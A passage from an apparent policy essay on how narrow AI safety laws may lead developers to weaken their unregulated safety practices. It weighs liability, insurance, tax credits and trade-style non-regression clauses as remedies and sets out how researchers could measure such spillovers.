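A general duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It can cover the six weeks of cyber testing without mentioning them, because a developer that cut its testing might have to pay damages after a cyberattack. The duty discourages a developer from weakening its safety practices for any reason, but only to the extent that the developer expects to pay damages.

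Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Two more weeks of testing would cost $2 billion and halve that chance, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so testing would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.5 billion. It has no financial reason to do the testing. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

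*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests compulsory insurance. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make the developer less careful, since someone else bears the loss. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-checking. Trout therefore recommends a requirement limited to catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer or one the developers own jointly. Developers couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, although the company didn't fund the research.

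Insurance and liability both have practical limits. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. A plaintiff would have to prove that two missing weeks of testing led to a particular attack, and the court could act only after the harm. Companies might also avoid writing down risks that a plaintiff could later quote.

### Paying for safety

Governments can also make safety work cheaper. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, tax relief for customers who buy certified AI systems, preference in government purchasing, and public awards. He models the research credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies had plenty of money but were spending it elsewhere. Arbel sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but later gave the team only 1–2%.

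A subsidy can be poor value if it pays for work that developers would have done anyway. If a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million, the government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra research. If the credit applied only to spending above $100 million, it would cost $2 million and reward each extra dollar just as well. But a developer that knew the credit was coming would have a reason to spend less beforehand.

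Developers could also claim the credit for research that mainly makes models more capable. Arbel argues that it would make little sense for them to divert modest subsidies into work that is already well funded, and he proposes audits to catch those that try. However, a developer could collect the credit without diverting any money by relabeling existing work as safety research. A credit that rewards only work auditors can measure can also displace safety work they can't measure.

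Government purchasing preferences can strengthen or weaken suppliers' safety terms. The US defence department used its purchasing power to demand looser terms in its dispute with Anthropic. A preference for suppliers with strict terms would help only if government agencies applied it consistently.

### What trade agreements forbid

The most direct remedy is to forbid developers from weakening safety practices that a rule doesn't cover. Many trade agreements contain similar provisions, called *non-regression clauses*, which forbid governments from cutting labour or environmental protection to attract business.

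The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has been in force since 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), its members must not weaken certain labour laws "in a manner affecting trade or investment", or repeatedly fail to enforce their labour laws with that effect. The post-Brexit trade agreement between Britain and the EU has a similar clause in its chapter on *Labour and Social Standards*. Neither side may reduce its labour and social protections below their level at the end of Britain's transition period in December 2020. Weak enforcement counts as a reduction, but governments keep "reasonable discretion" over how they use their labour inspectors.

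Under both clauses, a complainant must prove both that protection fell and that this affected trade or investment. The second can be much harder to show, as the United States found in a case against Guatemala. It brought the case under an earlier agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, after unions complained that Guatemala was failing to enforce its labour laws. One allegation was that the government hadn't made employers obey court orders to reinstate workers dismissed for organising. The panel ruled in June 2017, nine years after the unions filed their complaint, according to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, by the International Labor Rights Forum (ILRF).

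The panel agreed that Guatemala had repeatedly failed to enforce its law. It then asked whether the employers exported to other member countries or competed with imports from them, and whether the failures had given them a competitive advantage. The panel found such an advantage at only one company, a garment maker called Avandia, whose workers had little chance to organise for a long period. The case also involved shipping companies at a Guatemalan port. The United States had to show that these companies had saved money and passed enough of it on to exporters to give them an advantage. It was unable to show this and lost the case.

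The panel said it didn't need precise figures or employers' own records, but critics thought its approach made the clause almost impossible to enforce. ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure "Wrong Turn" in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* adds that two of the three panel members had no experience of labour law.

USMCA shifted the burden of proof by having its panels presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise. It also created a faster procedure for individual workplaces. If the United States believes that a Mexican factory is denying workers the right to organise, it can ask Mexico to review the case and may eventually impose tariffs on the factory's goods. The Congressional Research Service counts about 40 such cases. Many ended during the first review or with a plan to fix the problem, and only six involved a panel.

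This record is better evidence for quick complaints about specific workplaces than for non-regression clauses, because the cases are about workers' rights at particular factories, not laws that Mexico weakened to attract investment. The future of USMCA is also uncertain, because the United States refused in July 2026 to renew it in its current form, although it remains in force until 2036.

The USMCA text published by Global Affairs Canada forbids a government from weakening the protection in its environmental laws "in order to encourage trade or investment". A complainant must therefore show why the government acted, and governments can usually point to another reason, such as making housing cheaper.

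Britain gave that kind of reason for its planning reforms. *EU warns Britain's war on newts could violate Brexit deal* (Mathiesen and Stone, 2025) reports that a confidential EU document warned that plans to make building easier might breach the non-regression clauses. Britain's environmental watchdog had also worried that an early draft of the law weakened protection. According to a report for Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, the government accepted the watchdog's suggestions, but the European Commission is still concerned. The report doesn't say whether the non-regression clauses influenced the government.

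### Choosing a baseline for AI

A treaty could forbid governments from weakening their AI laws to attract developers. Its baseline would be easy to establish because laws are public. But to prevent the spillovers discussed here, a clause would have to bind developers, and their baseline would be harder to establish because much of what they do is secret. The table shows what different baselines would mean for a developer that currently tests for cyber risks for six weeks.

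| Baseline | What the developer would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its published policy on a fixed date | Keep whatever it had promised | Companies that promised little are free to do little |
| Its actual practice on a fixed date | Keep testing for six weeks | Six weeks may be too short for a later model |
| The highest level it has ever reached | Test for eight weeks in future if it once tries eight | Discourages experiments |
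| Common practice among leading developers | Follow the others | Allows everyone to weaken together |
| Its level of protection against each type of risk | Replace any testing it cuts with an equally good safeguard against cyberattacks | Someone has to compare the safeguards |

The last option resembles the labour clause in the agreement between Britain and the EU, which measures protection "overall" in each of five areas. A government can rearrange its rules on workplace safety, but it can't make up for weaker safety rules with stronger rights to consultation. Under a similar AI clause, a developer could substitute a team of expert hackers for two weeks of cyber testing, but not an image filter.

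A baseline set at a fixed date can also become outdated as standards rise elsewhere. According to The Wildlife Trusts' *Broken promises deregulation and declining nature* (2026), the EU has introduced or improved 28 environmental laws since Brexit that Britain hasn't matched. That count comes from a campaign group, but whatever the exact number, a non-regression clause wouldn't have required Britain to match those laws. For AI, a test that was adequate in 2026 might miss most of the dangerous abilities of a model released in 2028.

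Britain and the EU have now agreed to use a moving baseline for some subjects. Under this arrangement, called *dynamic alignment*, Britain will follow changes in EU law (Peers, 2026, *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations*). But a shared standard can also become a maximum. Nation.Cymru's *RSPCA* reports that the animal charity fears Britain can no longer adopt stricter rules on farm animals, because the government didn't secure an exception for them. An AI clause with a moving baseline should therefore state that developers may exceed it.

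A ban on weakening safety practices can also stop developers from trying stricter ones. Suppose two extra weeks of testing cost a developer 3 a year and have a 50% chance of being useful, in which case they are worth 5 a year, a net gain of 2. The developer plans for five years and will know after one whether the extra testing works. If the developer can drop the testing when it proves useless, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. If the developer has to continue for all five years, the expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so it never tries. The ban could avoid this by exempting trials that a developer announces in advance.

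The Guatemala case also suggests that the burden of proof should fall on the developer. A regulator would need a developer's sales figures and internal plans to show that a shorter test had won it customers. It would be more practical to presume that any cut reduces protection and let the developer show otherwise, for instance with evidence that its new tests find the same faults in less time.

### Notice and protection for ambitious promises

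A less restrictive option is to let developers weaken their terms but require them to disclose it. SB 53 already requires this for published frameworks, though only after the change. A stronger law could require notice before the change took effect and cover actual practice as well as written policy. A developer would then have to announce that it was cutting testing from six weeks to four, even if its policy had promised only "appropriate" testing.

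Advance notice requires little effort and gives staff, customers and regulators time to object. Britain's planning law is a modest example, since the watchdog commented while the government could still change the draft. But developers might give vague reasons, and public notices about security testing could help attackers. A confidential notice to the regulator would avoid helping attackers but put less pressure on the developer.

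If developers promise little because they fear fines, the law could protect promises that go beyond the legal minimum. In the earlier example, the risk of an honest dispute with the regulator was enough to stop a developer from promising six weeks of testing. If the law let the developer correct honest mistakes without a fine, the promise would again be worth making.

Any protection for developers who break their promises would have to exclude deliberate or hidden breaches. Otherwise developers could make impressive promises and ignore them, and enforcement would no longer give people a reason to trust what developers say. Regulators would also have to tell honest mistakes from deliberate breaches presented as mistakes, which is difficult when the promise is vague.

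### The case for narrow rules

Each remedy makes a law more complicated and gives opponents another reason to resist it. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. The many state laws that Curl and Rozenshtein counted also show that governments can pass narrow rules. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) is puzzled that writers who say they want targeted rules against AI disasters often oppose the actual bills.

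Narrow rules can also help governments learn how to regulate. Even a simple reporting requirement gives officials a reason to hire people who understand AI models and to agree on definitions that later laws can reuse. Arbel adds that safety practices that some companies adopt early can become the "reasonable care" that courts expect from others. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars.

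It is less clear that weak rules lead to strong ones. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) found examples where stronger regulation followed weak regulation and examples where it didn't. Where it did, a change in public opinion could have caused both. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. The results were mixed and sometimes in the opposite direction.

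Dickens also considers *regulation fatigue*, in which politicians who have passed one set of AI rules see no need for more. He finds the evidence on this just as unclear. Campaigning for weak rules can also take time away from campaigning for strong ones, though he sees little downside to endorsing a bill such as SB 53, which wasn't competing with a stronger one.

Dickens recognises that laws can affect voluntary safety practices. He suggests that companies required to publish and follow safety frameworks may write "toothless" ones. AI executives argue that regulation would get in the way of their own, more sensible safeguards, but he doubts this because of their record. He concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better. He sets a high bar for strong rules because he mainly wants to prevent human extinction and favours an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone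 can prove it safe. Rules he considers weak could still do a lot to prevent smaller harms.

Whether to pass a narrow rule now or wait for a broad law depends partly on how much the narrow rule weakens safety practices elsewhere and how long it delays the broad law. Suppose a narrow rule prevents 10 units of harm a year, but weaker practices elsewhere offset 30% of that, leaving a gain of 7. A broad law would gain 20 a year but can't pass for another three years. Passing the narrow rule now would gain 21 units in the meantime. If regulation fatigue then delays the broad law, each year of delay loses 13 units (20 minus 7). The narrow rule is still the better choice unless it delays the broad law by more than about 19 months. If the offset were 90%, a delay of two months would cancel the benefit.

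### How a study could detect a spillover

Nobody has measured how much weaker safety practices elsewhere offset the benefit of an AI rule, but researchers could at least check whether a rule affects the practices it leaves unregulated. They would record those practices at as many developers as possible before the rule took effect, then compare later changes at companies just above and just below a legal size threshold, such as SB 53's $500 million in yearly revenue. Companies near the threshold are useful to compare because a developer with $550 million in revenue is probably more similar to one with $450 million than to Google.

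| What to track | How to record it | What could mislead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Days and staff hours spent on each type of risk before each release | Automated tests may do the same work faster |
| Policy text | Dated copies, with a count of specific promises and exceptions | A company may test more or less than its policy requires |
| Safety staffing | Hours spent on legally required work and on other safety work | A company may give existing employees new job titles |

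The record of developers' AI policies could resemble UK in Changing Europe's *UK EU Divergence Tracker Q1 2026* (2026), which lists where British and EU rules moved closer together or further apart over three months. Two people could score each version of a policy without knowing which developers the law covers, so their expectations about where policies weaken would be less likely to bias the scores.

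Researchers can find policy texts online, but they would need companies' cooperation to learn about testing and staffing. A law could require developers to report testing and staffing figures confidentially to a regulator, without setting minimums. If the figures were public, companies might try to improve them without improving safety.

### Why the answer may remain uncertain

The main obstacle is the small number of frontier developers. Suppose a study compares three developers above the threshold with three below it. Researchers could ask how often a difference as large as the one they found would appear if the law had no effect and chance decided which companies it covered. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even the clearest possible result would occur by chance one time in 20.

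Testing time also changes for many other reasons. If the standard deviation of these changes across developers is about two weeks, a study with five developers on each side could reliably detect only a spillover of at least three and a half weeks or so. To detect a one-week spillover by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 63 developers on each side. They could follow several releases from each developer, but those releases aren't independent, because the same managers and budgets affect all of them.

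Developers also tend to have one safety policy for the whole world. If a company tests a single model for all its customers, researchers can't compare its testing in California with its testing elsewhere. Smaller developers may copy larger ones, which would hide a spillover, or gain resources from them, which would exaggerate it. Even a clear result for companies near $500 million in revenue might not apply to a company that earns $17 billion in three months.

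Developers can react before a law takes effect. Suppose a company tested new models for six weeks in June 2025, before SB 53 included its framework requirement. It cut testing to five weeks in November, after the governor signed the bill, and to four weeks the following February. A study that started in December would find a cut of one week instead of two. Researchers should therefore start recording safety practices as soon as lawmakers propose a rule, or earlier if developers already expect one.

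With so few companies, detailed internal records may be more useful than averages. If a manager writes that two cyber testers must move to the image filter because of the ban, the cause is fairly clear, though one memo can't show how common such decisions are. Researchers could combine both kinds of evidence when studying Illinois's audits, which start in 2028. During 2027, they could record testing time and staffing at the developers that will be audited, though some may already have begun to prepare.
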